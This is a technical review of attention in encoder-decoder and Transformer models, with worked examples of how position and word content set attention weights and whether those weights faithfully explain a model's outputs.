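# Attention weights in sequence-to-sequence models: position, content and explanation

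## Encoder-decoder models, attention weights and the two questions

Attention weights are numbers inside a neural network that set how much each element of an input sequence contributes to each element of the output. They came into wide use through machine translation, where a model translates a sentence from one language into another. When researchers plot the weights as a grid, with the source words along one side and the translated words along the other, the brightest square for a translated word is often at the source word it translates. The French word for "field", for example, has its brightest square at "field". Such a grid leaves open two questions about how the model works: whether the positions of the words or the words themselves set the weights, and whether the weights account for the model's output.

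### Encoder and decoder

In a sequence-to-sequence task such as translation, the input and output are both sequences, and their lengths can differ. Speech recognition is another example, with slices of audio as the input and text as the output. Question answering is a third, as Sutskever, Vinyals and Le (2014) noted when they proposed a general method for such tasks in *Sequence to Sequence Learning with Neural Networks*.

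Their method used two networks. The encoder read the input one word at a time and computed a hidden state, which is a vector (a list of numbers), at each position. The decoder then produced the output one word at a time, taking its own previous word as input at each step, until it produced a special end-of-sentence symbol. Both networks were recurrent, which means that each hidden state depends on the current word and the previous hidden state. The only link between the two was the encoder's final state, which became the decoder's starting state. Everything the decoder could use about the source sentence therefore had to fit in that state, which had 8,000 numbers in their model regardless of the sentence's length.

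The order of the source words had a large effect on this design's performance. When Sutskever and colleagues reversed the source sentences but not the target sentences, the model's BLEU score (a measure of overlap between machine and human reference translations, on a scale from 0 to 100) rose from 25.9 to 30.6. They had no complete explanation, but they suspected that reversal helped because it put the first few source words close to the first few target words.

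Bahdanau, Cho and Bengio (2014), in *Neural Machine Translation by Jointly Learning to Align and Translate*, conjectured that the fixed-length vector was a bottleneck, and they removed it. Their decoder computes a new weighted average of all the encoder's hidden states at every step. On English-to-French translation the new model scored 26.75 BLEU, against 17.82 for a model without attention that they trained on the same data. The older design got much worse as sentences grew longer, while the new one showed no decline even at 50 words or more. The comparison does not completely isolate the effect of attention, because the new model also had a second encoder network that ran backwards through the sentence. Sutskever and colleagues also reported good results on long sentences without attention, after they reversed the word order of the source sentences. Even so, attention soon became a standard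 part of translation models.

### From attention scores to an output word

In the simple form that Aitken, Cao and colleagues (2021), in *Understanding How Encoder-Decoder Architectures Attend*, analysed, the computation starts from two hidden states: $h^E_t$, the encoder's state at input position $t$, and $h^D_s$, the decoder's state at output position $s$. Their dot product (multiply the matching entries and add up the results) is the attention score:

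$$a_{st} = h^D_s \cdot h^E_t$$

The softmax function then turns the scores for one output position into attention weights. It raises $e$ to the power of each score and divides by the total over all input positions, so that the weights are positive and sum to 1:

$$\alpha_{st} = \frac{e^{a_{st}}}{\sum_{t'} e^{a_{st'}}}$$

The weighted sum of the encoder states is the context vector, $c_s = \sum_t \alpha_{st} h^E_t$. A linear layer, the readout, turns the context vector (in some models together with the decoder state) into one number for each word in the output vocabulary. The word with the highest number becomes the output. Bahdanau and colleagues used a small neural network to compute the score. Luong, Pham and Manning (2015), in *Effective Approaches to Attention-based Neural Machine Translation*, tried the plain dot product instead and found it worked well when attention covered the whole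 sentence.

Suppose a model is translating "the green field" into French as "le champ vert". It has produced "le" and must now produce the second word. Real hidden states have hundreds of entries, but two are enough to follow the arithmetic. The decoder state is (1, 2), and the invented encoder states are as follows.

| Source word | Encoder state | Attention score | $e^{\text{score}}$ | Attention weight |
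|---|---|---|---|---|
| the | (1, 0) | 1 | 2.72 | 0.09 |
| green | (0, 1) | 2 | 7.39 | 0.24 |
| field | (1, 1) | 3 | 20.09 | 0.67 |

The context vector is 0.09 × (1, 0) + 0.24 × (0, 1) + 0.67 × (1, 1), or about (0.76, 0.91). Suppose the readout holds the vector (1, −1) for "le", (1, 1) for "champ" and (−1, 1) for "vert". Their dot products with the context vector are −0.15, 1.67 and 0.15. A second softmax, over the vocabulary, gives "champ" a probability of 0.72. The model outputs "champ", and a heatmap of the step would show a bright square at "field".

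### Queries, keys, heads and position codes

In this simple version an encoder state does two jobs: it enters the score, and it enters the weighted sum. Vaswani, Shazeer and colleagues (2017), in *Attention Is All You Need*, separated them when they built the Transformer, an architecture that drops recurrence and relies on attention throughout. Learned matrices turn hidden states into queries, keys and values. A query comes from the position that receives information, and its dot product with a key gives the score. The weights then multiply the values:

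$$\text{Attention}(Q,K,V) = \text{softmax}\left(\frac{QK^T}{\sqrt{d_k}}\right)V$$

Here $d_k$ is the number of entries in a key vector. Vectors with more entries tend to give larger dot products. Vaswani and colleagues divided the dot products by $\sqrt{d_k}$ because they suspected that very large scores push the softmax into a range where its gradients are close to zero, which leaves little signal for training.

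A Transformer runs this computation several times in parallel, each time with its own matrices, and each run is called a head. The original model had eight heads per layer and six decoder layers, so it computed 48 sets of weights over the source sentence for each output word. A single heatmap for such a model shows either one head or an average of several.

Those 48 sets belong to cross-attention, in which the queries come from the decoder and the keys and values come from the encoder's output. In self-attention, all three come from the same sequence. Encoder self-attention lets every position draw on every other, while a mask in the decoder blocks later positions so that a prediction cannot depend on words the model has not yet produced. The grids of source words against translated words show cross-attention, but self-attention affects how to read them. After a layer of encoder self-attention,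 the hidden state at "field" may also contain information about "green". The same is true of the bidirectional encoder of Bahdanau and colleagues, where each state carries information about the whole sentence, with a focus on nearby words. A weight on the third position may therefore reflect information about other words as well as the third.

Dropping recurrence creates a problem with word order, since a weighted sum comes out the same in whatever order its terms stand. Vaswani and colleagues solved it by adding a position code to each word's vector at the bottom of the network. For position $pos$, the entries of the code come in pairs, with $i$ numbering the pairs and $d$ the length of the vector:

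$$PE_{(pos,2i)} = \sin\left(pos/10000^{2i/d}\right), \quad PE_{(pos,2i+1)} = \cos\left(pos/10000^{2i/d}\right)$$

Vaswani et al. chose sines and cosines for the position codes in "Attention Is All You Need" because the code for a position $k$ steps further on is a linear function of the code for the current position. They expected this to make it easy for a model to learn weights that depend on relative distance. Codes learned during training gave nearly identical results.

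### Three simplified architectures

Full Transformers have too many components to show clearly what determines the attention weights. Aitken and colleagues therefore compared three simplified models that differ only in recurrence and attention. In the table, $F$ is the function that computes a hidden state, $x_t$ is the vector for the input word and $p_t$ is its position code.

| Model | Encoder state | What the readout receives |
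|---|---|---|
| Recurrent without attention | $h_t = F(h_{t-1}, x_t)$ | decoder state |
| Recurrent with attention | $h_t = F(h_{t-1}, x_t)$ | decoder state and context vector |
| Attention-only | $h_t = F(0, x_t + p_t)$ | context vector |

The recurrent model without attention is essentially the 2014 design of Sutskever and colleagues, in which the decoder starts from the encoder's last state. The attention-only model keeps the recurrent function but feeds it zero in place of the previous state. Aitken and colleagues built the feed-forward network in this unusual way to keep the two attention models as alike as possible, and they found the same qualitative behaviour when they swapped in an ordinary feed-forward layer.

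The attention-only model is a heavily simplified Transformer. It has one head and no self-attention, and it uses the same hidden states as queries, keys and values. Each encoder state depends only on one word and its position, which makes the model easy to analyze but also quite different from the systems people use.

### What sets the weights

Suppose a model must replace each letter with its place in the alphabet, so that B, A, C becomes 2, 1, 3. A heatmap of its attention weights might show a clean diagonal, with each output drawing on the input at the same position. The model could produce this diagonal by counting, in which case the decoder state at the third step has a high dot product with whichever encoder state is third. It could produce the same diagonal by matching, in which case that decoder state has a high dot product with the encoder state for C, wherever C appears in the input.

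Other tasks distinguish the two mechanisms. If the model must sort letters alphabetically, the A that belongs first in the output may be anywhere in the input, so the model cannot find it by counting. For a trained model on a given task, Aitken and colleagues separate the mechanisms more directly by splitting the hidden states into a part that depends on position, a part that depends on the word, and a remainder.

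Luong and colleagues drew an older, related distinction that means something different. They called a score "content-based" if it compares the decoder state with the encoder states, and "location-based" if it uses the decoder state alone. On English-to-German translation, the location-based model scored 18.1 BLEU, while two content-based models that also attended to the whole sentence scored 18.6 and 17.3, so neither kind translated clearly better. The location-based weights agreed less well with word alignments, which are records, usually made by people, of which source word corresponds to which target word. The location-based model had an alignment error rate of 0.39, against 0.34 and 0.36 for two other content-based models. But those two also restricted attention to a small window of source positions, which may account for part of the gap.

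The case for using both position and content is stronger in speech. *Attention-Based Models for Speech Recognition* (2015) proposed a hybrid in which the previous step's weights narrow down the candidate positions and content selects among them. A mechanism that uses only content has trouble distinguishing fragments that sound alike. One that uses only location would have to predict the distance from one speech sound to the next, which varies a great deal.

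These labels describe the inputs to the formula. A dot product of two hidden states is therefore called content-based, but a hidden state encodes a word's position as well as the word itself, through recurrence or the position code. The learned weights could still depend on position alone.

### Whether the weights explain the output

Attention heatmaps of translations go back to Bahdanau and colleagues, who plotted the weights for four sentences. In one, the model translated "European Economic Area" as "zone économique européenne", and the highest weights moved ahead to "Area" and then back one word at a time. They wrote that the plots show which source positions the model treated as more important for each target word. It was natural to read the weights as a softer version of the explicit word alignments that earlier statistical translation systems depended on. Li (2022), in *Word Alignment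 in the Era of Deep Learning*, traces attention to the idea of word alignment. Jain and Wallace (2019), in *Attention is not Explanation*, later stated the assumption behind this use of the weights, that highly weighted words are responsible for the output, and disputed it for text classifiers.

The worked example shows why the assumption needs testing. The weight on "field" was 0.67 and the model produced "champ". If all three weights are replaced with one third, the context vector becomes (0.67, 0.67) and "champ" remains the most likely output, with a probability of 0.65 instead of 0.72. The word "field" may well matter, since its state remains in the average, but the large weight on it made little difference. With other readout vectors, the same change in weights could have changed the output, although the heatmap of the original weights would have looked the same.

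Jacovi and Goldberg (2020), in *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems*, distinguish faithful explanations from plausible ones. An explanation is faithful if it accurately represents the reasoning behind the model's prediction, and plausible if people find it convincing. An explanation can have one property without the other. They imagine a system that highlights random content words when the model is right and random punctuation when it is wrong. Users would learn to trust the better-looking heatmaps and would make better decisions, although the highlighted words had nothing to do with the prediction. They therefore hold that human judgement cannot measure faithfulness. A bright square linking "field" to "champ" convinces anyone who knows French, whatever the model computed. They treat a heatmap as a claim to test, for instance by erasing the highlighted words to see whether the output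 changes. They expect faithfulness to be a matter of degree and to vary with the model, the task and the input.

We can know what sets the weights without knowing whether they are faithful. In the letter-to-number task, a model that sets its weights only by counting positions puts its weight on the third position whatever letter is there. The state at that position still encodes the letter, and the readout turns it into the right number. Aitken and colleagues found this in the attention models they trained on such a task. In those models, the heatmap correctly shows which input determines the output, even though that input's identity played no part in setting the weights. Weights can also depend on content and still be unfaithful. In the "green field" example, the scores could have come entirely from matching words by meaning, and equal weights would still have produced "champ". Faithfulness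 depends on how the rest of the network uses the context vector, so testing it requires changing the weights or the inputs and observing the output.

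## Splitting a hidden state into position, input and remainder

Counting positions and matching words can produce the same attention heatmap, so Aitken and colleagues looked for the difference in the hidden states behind it. They first average a trained model's hidden states at each position over many inputs. This average keeps what the states at that position have in common, while the effects of particular words mostly average out. They then subtract it from each state and average the results over all occurrences of a word, which gives that word's typical contribution regardless of position. The remainder is the part of each state that neither average captures.

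### The three parts

Let $h^E_{t,\alpha}$ be the encoder state at position $t$ of test sequence $\alpha$. The position component is the mean over the $N_t$ test sequences that are long enough to reach position $t$:

$$\mu^E_t = \frac{1}{N_t}\sum_{\alpha} h^E_{t,\alpha}$$

The input component of a word $x$ is a mean over all $N_x$ places where $x$ occurs in the test set, at any position:

$$\chi^E_x = \frac{1}{N_x}\sum_{(t,\alpha)\,:\,x_{t,\alpha}=x}\left(h^E_{t,\alpha}-\mu^E_t\right)$$

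The remainder is the difference between the actual state and these two averages, so that for any state

$$h^E_t = \mu^E_t + \chi^E_x + \Delta h^E_t$$

The decoder's states split the same way, $h^D_s = \mu^D_s + \chi^D_y + \Delta h^D_s$, where $y$ is the decoder's current input, the word it has just produced.

The three parts always add up to the hidden state, because the remainder is defined as what is left after subtracting the position and input components. If the remainder is large, position and word alone account for little of the state. Scarce data can also make the remainder look too small. If a word occurs only once in the test set, its input component equals everything left after subtracting the position component, so its remainder is exactly zero. Averages at late positions are also affected by sequence length. For example, the average at position 20 covers only sequences of at least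 20 words, so it includes anything that distinguishes long sequences from short ones.

### Nine dot products

With three parts on each side, the attention score expands into nine dot products:

$$
\begin{aligned}
a_{st} ={}& \mu^D_s\cdot\mu^E_t + \mu^D_s\cdot\chi^E_x + \mu^D_s\cdot\Delta h^E_t \\
&+ \chi^D_y\cdot\mu^E_t + \chi^D_y\cdot\chi^E_x + \chi^D_y\cdot\Delta h^E_t \\
&+ \Delta h^D_s\cdot\mu^E_t + \Delta h^D_s\cdot\chi^E_x + \Delta h^D_s\cdot\Delta h^E_t
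\end{aligned}
$$

The table gives the meaning of each term. The rows are the decoder's parts and the columns are the encoder's.

| | Encoder position | Encoder input | Encoder remainder |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Decoder position** | Output step $s$ favours input position $t$, whatever the words | Output step $s$ favours source word $x$, wherever it stands | Output step $s$ favours a word in a particular setting, such as after a certain other word |
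| **Decoder input** | After producing $y$, the decoder favours position $t$ | After producing $y$, it favours source word $x$ | After producing $y$, it favours a word in a particular setting |
| **Decoder remainder** | What else the decoder state holds, such as earlier outputs, favours position $t$ | The same information favours source word $x$ | The same information favours a word in a particular setting |

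Any of these terms can also be negative, which lowers the decoder's attention to the position or word instead of raising it. Only the first term, position with position, is the same for every input. The other eight can change with the words in the source, the output so far, or both.

The expansion also works for models with learned queries and keys. If $Q$ and $K$ are the query and key matrices, the first term becomes $(Q\mu^D_s)\cdot(K\mu^E_t)$, and the other eight change in the same way. In their appendix, Aitken and colleagues write the score for such models as a query times a value vector. The value vector must be a misprint for the key vector, since the position term they then report contains the key matrix.

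### Two positions and two words

Suppose a model has two input positions and two words, A and B, and the four inputs AA, AB, BA and BB are equally common. The encoder adds (2, 0, 0) at the first position and (0, 2, 0) at the second. It also adds (0, 0, 1) for A and (0, 0, −1) for B, so the state for A at the first position is (2, 0, 1). A and B are equally common at each position, so their contributions cancel in the position averages. The position components are therefore (2, 0, 0) and (0, 2, 0), the input components are (0, 0, 1) and (0, 0, −1), and the remainder is zero everywhere.

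Now let the decoder state be (2, 0, 0). Its dot product with any state at the first position is 4, and with any state at the second it is 0. The softmax gives weights of 0.98 and 0.02 for all four inputs. The words don't affect the weights because the word vectors are at right angles to the decoder state. They still reach the readout through the context vector, whose third entry is 0.96 for AB and −0.96 for BA, so the readout can tell the two inputs apart.

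Adding (0, 0, 3) to the decoder state changes this.

| Decoder state | Input | Scores | Weights |
|---|---|---|---|
| (2, 0, 0) | any | 4 and 0 | 0.98 and 0.02 |
| (2, 0, 3) | AB | 7 and −3 | 1.00 and 0.00 |
| (2, 0, 3) | BA | 1 and 3 | 0.12 and 0.88 |
| (2, 0, 3) | AA | 7 and 3 | 0.98 and 0.02 |
| (2, 0, 3) | BB | 1 and −3 | 0.98 and 0.02 |

For BA, most of the weight moves to the second position, because attention now goes to A. When both words are the same, position determines the weights, as before.

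Which of the nine terms accounts for this depends on when the decoder state contains the extra (0, 0, 3). If it is there at this output step for every input, it is part of the average state at that step and so belongs to the decoder's position component. The weights then follow A through the term that pairs decoder position with encoder input, so they can depend on the words even when the decoder state has only a position component. If the extra part appears only after the decoder has produced a certain word, it belongs mostly to the decoder's input component, and the term that pairs decoder input with encoder input accounts for most of the effect.

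### When the split is exact

The example leaves no remainder because its encoder simply adds a vector for the position to a vector for the word. An attention-only model would do the same if its function $F$ were linear, since Aitken and colleagues point out that in that case

$$F(0, x_t + p_t) = F(0, x_t) + F(0, p_t)$$

The first term depends only on the word, and the second only on the position code. If each word is equally common at every position, the two averages recover these terms exactly, except that the average word's contribution, which is a constant, moves from the input component to the position component.

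Real networks are not linear. In one version of the attention-only model, $F$ ends in a tanh function, which flattens large values towards 1 or −1. Suppose two equally common words contribute 1 and −1 to one entry of the hidden state before the tanh, and the position code contributes 0 at the first position and 2 at the second. After the tanh, the two words differ by 1.52 at the first position but by only 0.23 at the second, where the curve is nearly flat. The input component must have the same value at both positions, which is 0.44 for the word that contributes 1. Because the word's effect depends on its position, this leaves a remainder of 0.32 at the first position and −0.32 at the second.

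Recurrence also adds to the remainder, even when $F$ is linear, because the state at "field" differs after "green" and after "the", and neither average can capture that difference. The effect is most severe in the recurrent model without attention, where the remainders were so large that Aitken and colleagues concluded the split gave little insight.

Layer normalisation, which rescales each hidden state to a standard size, also complicates the split in full Transformers. The rescaling depends on the word and the position together, so it mixes the two. Gibson (2025), in *Decomposing Attention To Find Context-Sensitive Neurons*, dealt with this in the first layer of GPT-2 Small, a language model with only self-attention, by using the model's own word vectors and position codes instead of averages. Gibson approximated each key as the sum of a position part and a content part, then compared the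 resulting attention weights with the true ones. Typically about 5% of the total weight ended up at different positions. The error is small, but Gibson measured it on six heads that spread their attention widely and depend only weakly on content, so the approximation may be less accurate for heads that depend strongly on particular words.

### Shares of the score

To compare the nine terms across tasks, Aitken and colleagues give each a share of the score. If $a^{(I)}_{st}$ is the $I$-th term, its share is

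$$A^{(I)}_{st} = \frac{|a^{(I)}_{st}|}{\sum_{J=1}^{9}|a^{(J)}_{st}|}$$

The share contributed by each pair of components was computed for the largest attention scores and averaged over the output steps. In the example with decoder state (2, 0, 3) and input AB, the largest score is 7, at the first position. If the whole decoder state is a position component, 4 of the 7 comes from pairing position with position and 3 from pairing position with input, so the shares are 57% and 43%.

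The absolute values keep every share between 0 and 1, but they remove the signs. For the input BA, the two terms at the first position are 4 and −3, so the shares are again 57% and 43%, although the score is now 1 instead of 7. Terms can also oppose each other in trained models. In one task that Aitken and colleagues used, the word "twice" means that the previous command should be repeated, and their attention-only model uses negative terms to shift attention from "twice" to the word before it. Aitken and colleagues found this by plotting the signed terms, since the shares alone would not show it.

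A more serious problem comes from the softmax. It divides by a sum over the input positions, so adding the same number to every score for one output word multiplies the numerator and denominator by the same factor and leaves the weights unchanged. (One line of the paper's notation suggests a sum over output positions, but the formula beside it uses input positions, and only that choice makes the weights for each output word sum to 1.) But the terms' shares of each score do change. If every vector in the example gets a fourth entry, with 5 in both encoder position components and 2 in the decoder state, both scores rise by 10. For BA they become 11 and 13, and the weights are still 0.12 and 0.88, but the position-position term's share of the larger score goes from zero to 77%.

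A large share for position is therefore weak evidence that position determines the weights, unless the term also varies across input positions. One remedy would be to subtract each term's average over the input positions before computing the shares. In the example, this gives 40% to the position-position term and 60% to the position-input term, with or without the added 10. Aitken and colleagues provide stronger evidence with heatmaps they made by applying the softmax to the position-position term alone. If such a heatmap matches the full one, position is enough to explain the weights, and a constant cannot produce the match.

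The shares also concern scores, and a share of a score is not a share of a weight. Gibson writes the relation out for a score that is the sum of a position part and a content part. The softmax turns that sum into a product:

$$\alpha_{st} = \frac{e^{\text{position}_t}\,e^{\text{content}_t}}{\sum_{t'} e^{\text{position}_{t'}}\,e^{\text{content}_{t'}}}$$

For BA in the original three-number example, the position factors are 54.6 and 1, and the content factors are 0.05 and 20.1. Their products are 2.7 and 20.1, which give the weights of 0.12 and 0.88. The second position has the larger score, which comes entirely from matching A. Position still affects the result, because without the factor of 54.6 the first position would have a weight of only 0.002. A breakdown of the largest score misses this effect because the position term is part of the smaller score.

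Kamath, Ameisen and colleagues (2025), in *Tracing Attention Computation Through Feature Interactions*, acknowledge the same limitation in a finer decomposition, which they applied to Anthropic's language model Claude 3.5 Haiku. They write each hidden state as a sum of features, which are recurring directions found by a separately trained network, and expand the score into dot products between pairs of features. This explains the score at one position but does not directly explain the competition between positions. Their method gives the terms for every position, including negative ones, but they still have to search by hand for those that lower a score.

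### When words and positions go together

The worked example assumed that each word was equally common at both positions. This is also true of Aitken and colleagues' simplest artificial task, where they drew every word at random regardless of its position. In ordinary text, how common a word is depends on position, since full stops come mostly at the end and some words tend to open a sentence.

Suppose that A now stands first in three quarters of the inputs and B stands second in three quarters, while the encoder stays the same. The position components become (2, 0, 0.5) and (0, 2, −0.5), because each position's average is now weighted towards its more common word. The third entry of A's input component falls from 1 to 0.75. A also now has a remainder of −0.25 in that entry when it stands first and 0.75 when it stands second, although the encoder still only adds two vectors. For the input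 AB and the decoder state (2, 0, 3), the position-position term's share rises from 57% to 65%.

The shift goes towards position because the method subtracts the position average first. Whatever word and position have in common therefore ends up in the position component. In the extreme case, a start symbol that appears only at the decoder's first step has an input component of zero, because subtracting the average for that step removes everything the symbol contributes. A large position component in a translation model may therefore partly reflect which words usually occur where, rather than coming purely from counting. It is still the same for every sentence, so it cannot respond to the particular words of one sentence.

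### Averaging over sequences instead of words

Song and Zhong (2024), in *Uncovering hidden geometry in Transformers via disentangling position and context*, use a related decomposition for trained Transformers. They take $C$ sequences of equal length $T$ and write the state at position $t$ of sequence $c$ as

$$h_{c,t} = m + \text{pos}_t + \text{ctx}_c + \text{resid}_{c,t}$$

Here $m$ is the mean of all the states. The position vector $\text{pos}_t$ is the average at position $t$ over all sequences, minus $m$. The context vector $\text{ctx}_c$ is the average over all positions of sequence $c$, also minus $m$. The residual is whatever is left. Song and Zhong compare this to two-way analysis of variance, a statistical method that attributes differences in a measurement to two factors. Their factors are position and sequence, whereas Aitken and colleagues use position and word.

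In the two-word example, the global mean is (1, 1, 0) and the position vectors are (1, −1, 0) and (−1, 1, 0). The context vector is (0, 0, 1) for AA and (0, 0, −1) for BB. It is zero for both AB and BA, so the information about which letter is where is entirely in the residual. Averaging over words would show that A and B have opposite vectors, which averaging over sequences does not show. But if every state in a text about football shares some vector, averaging over sequences will recover it, while averaging over words will leave most of it in the remainder. Song and Zhong found that context vectors cluster by document and topic. They also say that the residual is not negligible and contains information about individual tokens (the words or pieces of words that a Transformer processes).

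Averaging over sequences has a statistical advantage because every sequence has a state at every position, so sequence and position cannot be correlated the way words and positions are. It also does not require enough occurrences of each word, which are hard to get with a large vocabulary, such as the 30,000 words in the translation experiments of Aitken and colleagues.

For the attention scores, Song and Zhong combine the context vector and residual into a single vector, $\text{cvec}$, and set the global mean aside. This leaves four terms instead of nine. With $W$ for the product of the query and key matrices, they are

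$$\text{pos}^\top W\,\text{pos}' + \text{pos}^\top W\,\text{cvec}' + \text{cvec}^\top W\,\text{pos}' + \text{cvec}^\top W\,\text{cvec}'$$

where the prime marks the position that receives attention. They plot each term as its own heatmap, which shows whether a head's pattern comes mainly from position or from everything else.

A context vector is the same at every position of its sequence, so on the key side it adds the same amount to every score, and the softmax leaves the weights unchanged. Within a single text, only the residual can distinguish one key's content from another's, even though the context vector identifies the topic.

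The global mean also cancels on the key side. It does not cancel on the query side, where its product with each key's position vector varies by position. Song and Zhong conclude that the mean has little effect on how to read the heatmaps, since a constant added to all scores changes nothing, but this reasoning covers only the key side. In one of their tests, they put the mean back because it helped the position scores peak at a token's own position, which a constant could not have done.

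### From averages to causes

The nine terms add up to the score the model computes, so each contributes to it. The averages don't show whether the position component really comes from position, or whether the model would behave differently without it. Aitken and colleagues addressed the first question by feeding the network zeros in place of words, which produced states close to the position components.

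Removing the position vector tests whether attention scores depend on it. Dong, Li and colleagues (2024), in *Exploring Context Window of Large Language Models via Decomposed Positional Vectors*, computed position vectors from the same averages as Song and Zhong, using variants of TinyLlama, a 1.1-billion-parameter language model. They subtracted these vectors from the queries and keys and recomputed the attention scores. The first few tokens of a text receive very high scores in the original models, and these scores dropped sharply after the subtraction. The drop appeared whether or not the position vector included the global mean, so the mean alone does not explain it. However, subtraction can produce queries and keys unlike any in the model's training, which may account for some of the change.

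Kamath and colleagues also examined the model's output. When a text mentions "Aunt Sally" and later breaks off after "Aunt", Claude 3.5 Haiku completes it with "Sally". In the heads that carried this information, features marking the first "Sally" as the name of an aunt or uncle contributed heavily to the attention scores. When the researchers suppressed those features in the score calculation only, the model stopped repeating "Sally" and predicted generic names for an aunt. The decomposition had suggested which features to suppress, but only the change in output showed that the model depended on them.

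A third approach isolates one factor by holding the other fixed, which avoids the problem of correlated factors. In *Decomposing Query-Key Feature Interactions Using Contrastive Covariances*, Lee, Belinkov and colleagues (2026) trained a single attention head to find the item that matched a query on two attributes. To isolate one attribute, they averaged the products of queries and keys that matched on it and subtracted the average for pairs that did not, keeping the other attribute the same in both sets. Swapping the parts for both attributes between two keys moved all of the attention from one item to the other, while swapping random parts of the same size moved much less.

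The head did not always store the attributes as Lee and colleagues had defined them. It split them into smaller independent pieces when it had enough dimensions, and the attributes overlapped when it had too few. Lee and colleagues caution that features chosen by people may not match the units a model uses. Position and word are also categories chosen by people. For instance, if a model tracked how far each word is from the last comma, the split into position and input would leave most of that information in the remainder.

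## What drives attention in five tasks

Aitken and colleagues applied this split to models they had trained on five tasks. The tasks differ in how well one fixed attention heatmap would work for every input. A diagonal heatmap is enough for replacing words one at a time, while sorting needs a different one for nearly every input.

| Task | Example | Expected attention |
|---|---|---|
| Word substitution | B A C A D → 2 1 3 1 4 | Diagonal |
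| Reversed substitution | B A C A D → 4 1 3 1 2 | Diagonal running the other way |
| Alphabetical sorting | B C A D → A B C D | Different for each input |
| SCAN commands | run left → LTURN RUN | Near the diagonal, with local exceptions |
| English to French | green field → champ vert | Near the diagonal, with more exceptions later in the sentence |

### Word substitution

In the substitution task, each input word corresponds to exactly one output word. Aitken and colleagues built phrases of 15 to 20 words by drawing at random from a small vocabulary, which had three words in the models they plotted. The trained networks reached 100% accuracy on test phrases.

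The hidden states show that the models count positions in this task. Matching words would not help the decoder, because the words are independent of each other and nothing it has produced so far predicts the next one. With only three distinct words in 15 or more positions, each word also usually appears several times. When Aitken and colleagues plotted the encoder's position components, the points formed an approximate circle, with each new position a step further round. The decoder's position components formed a similar circle, and encoder and decoder components were closest in direction when the input and output positions were the same.

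On perfect circles it is easy to see why this gives a diagonal. If both circles start at the same angle and advance by an angle $\omega$ at each step, then

$$\mu^D_s\cdot\mu^E_t = R\cos(\omega(s-t))$$

where $R$ is the product of the two vectors' lengths. The score is highest at $t = s$, but the peak is broad. With 20 positions evenly spaced around the circle, the neighbouring position is 18 degrees away and its score is still 95% of the maximum. For the softmax to give that neighbour only a hundredth of the weight at the peak, $R$ has to be about 94. The recurrent model has room for this, since its states have 128 entries between −1 and 1 and their dot products can reach 128.

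The other eight terms contribute little. The encoder's remainder is negligible, and the decoder state consists almost entirely of its position component. The position components are also nearly orthogonal to the other components, so the word at a position barely changes its score. A heatmap of the position-position term alone is close to the full one.

Two further checks support this account. When Aitken and colleagues replaced the words with zeros, the attention-only model's hidden states differed from the position components by only about 7% in the encoder and 8% in the decoder. In the recurrent model with attention, the differences were 7% and 19%. They also replaced the decoder's inputs, which are normally its own previous outputs, with zeros in a trained attention-only model, and it still got every word right.

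### From the right position to the right word

Attention by position selects the right encoder state, but the model still has to translate the word. It does this through the input components, which work together with the readout vectors as a dictionary. The readout vector for "1" points in the same direction as the input component for A, the vector for "2" in the same direction as the one for B, and so on.

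With three words, the input components point towards the corners of a triangle. Suppose they have length 1 and are 120 degrees apart, and the readout vectors are identical to them. The readout for "1" then has a dot product of 1 with A's component and −½ with those of B and C. If $w_A$ is the total attention weight on all positions that hold an A, the number the readout gives to "1" is

$$w_A - \tfrac{1}{2}(1-w_A) = 1.5\,w_A - 0.5$$

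The same formula holds for the other two words, so the model outputs the translation of whichever word has the most total weight. This works even when the attention is not sharp. A model that put 0.4 of the weight on the correct position, which holds an A, and spread the rest over neighbours would still be right if those neighbours included another A or were split between B and C. The position components also enter the context vector, but they hardly affect the choice because they are nearly at right angles to the input components and so to these readout vectors.

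In the recurrent model with attention, the readout receives both the decoder state and the context vector. The readout vectors for the decoder state are nearly the same for every word except the end-of-sentence symbol, so the decoder state adds about the same amount to each of the other words' logits. The choice among those words therefore depends almost entirely on the context vector.

### Reversing the output

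When the output has to be in reverse order, the models use the same mechanism, except that one of the two paths of position components flips. The decoder's first component then lines up with the encoder's last, and the heatmap shows a diagonal running the other way. The input components and readout vectors behave as before.

If the phrases vary in length, the position-position term cannot order the scores correctly for all of them, because it is the same for every phrase. In a phrase of 20 words, the second output comes from position 19, so position 19 must have a higher score than position 18. In a phrase of 19 words, the second output comes from position 18, so the order of the two scores must be the opposite.

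The recurrent decoder starts from the encoder's last state, which could contain information about the phrase's length. That information would mostly be in the decoder's remainder, since it differs between phrases at the same step. The attention-only decoder has only its position code and its previous output word, and neither indicates the length. Aitken and colleagues describe the reversed task as otherwise identical to word substitution, where lengths varied, but they don't report accuracy or a separate length range for it. Position alone can fully explain a correct reversal only if the phrases were all the same length.

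### Alphabetical sorting

A model cannot use position alone to sort letters that arrive in random order, and the average heatmap for this task is flat. Aitken and colleagues found that the position-position term was negligible, as expected. The largest contribution came from the decoder's remainder paired with the encoder's input component.

The encoder's half of this term is easy to interpret, since it lets the decoder find an A at any position. The decoder's half is less clear. A simple sorter could work from the last letter it produced. After B, it would give C the highest score, then D, and so on, and the softmax would give the most weight to the first of these letters present in the input. That mechanism would appear mainly in the term that pairs decoder input with encoder input. It would also fail on repeated letters, because the correct output after one B depends on whether the input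 has another B still to be output.

The large remainder term means that the decoder uses something beyond the typical effect of its last letter. In a recurrent model, that could be a record of the letters it has already produced, or information about the whole input from the encoder's last state. In an attention-only model, the decoder state depends only on the output step and the last letter, so the remainder can only reflect how these two combine. Aitken and colleagues do not say which architecture they used for their sorting example, so it isn't clear which explanation applies. They also don't report sorting accuracy or numerical shares for the nine terms, so this result is less detailed than those for the other tasks.

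### SCAN commands

The fourth task uses short commands in a simplified form of English. Lake and Baroni (2017) introduced the SCAN dataset in *Generalization without Systematicity* to test whether networks can carry out new combinations of familiar instructions. It has 20,910 commands built from 13 words, and each output is a sequence drawn from six possible actions. For example, "jump opposite left and walk thrice" becomes LTURN LTURN JUMP WALK WALK WALK. Commands have at most nine words, but the outputs can be much longer. The four-word command "jump around left thrice" requires 24 actions.

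Aitken and colleagues kept six of the words: "run", "walk", "jump", "and", "left" and "twice". They left out commands that apply two rules at once, such as "jump left twice". This leaves nine simple commands (each of the three verbs alone, with "left" or with "twice") and 81 ways to join two of them with "and", for the total of 90 short commands they report. They strung these together at random, separated by full stops, to make longer phrases.

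The commands were selected partly to avoid those that need attention far from the diagonal, so the large role of position in this task is partly a result of that selection. The length of the phrases is also uncertain, because the main text gives a range of 15 to 20 words and the appendix gives 10 to 15 for the same experiments. This matters little for the general pattern, but reproducing the exact numbers would require knowing which range was used.

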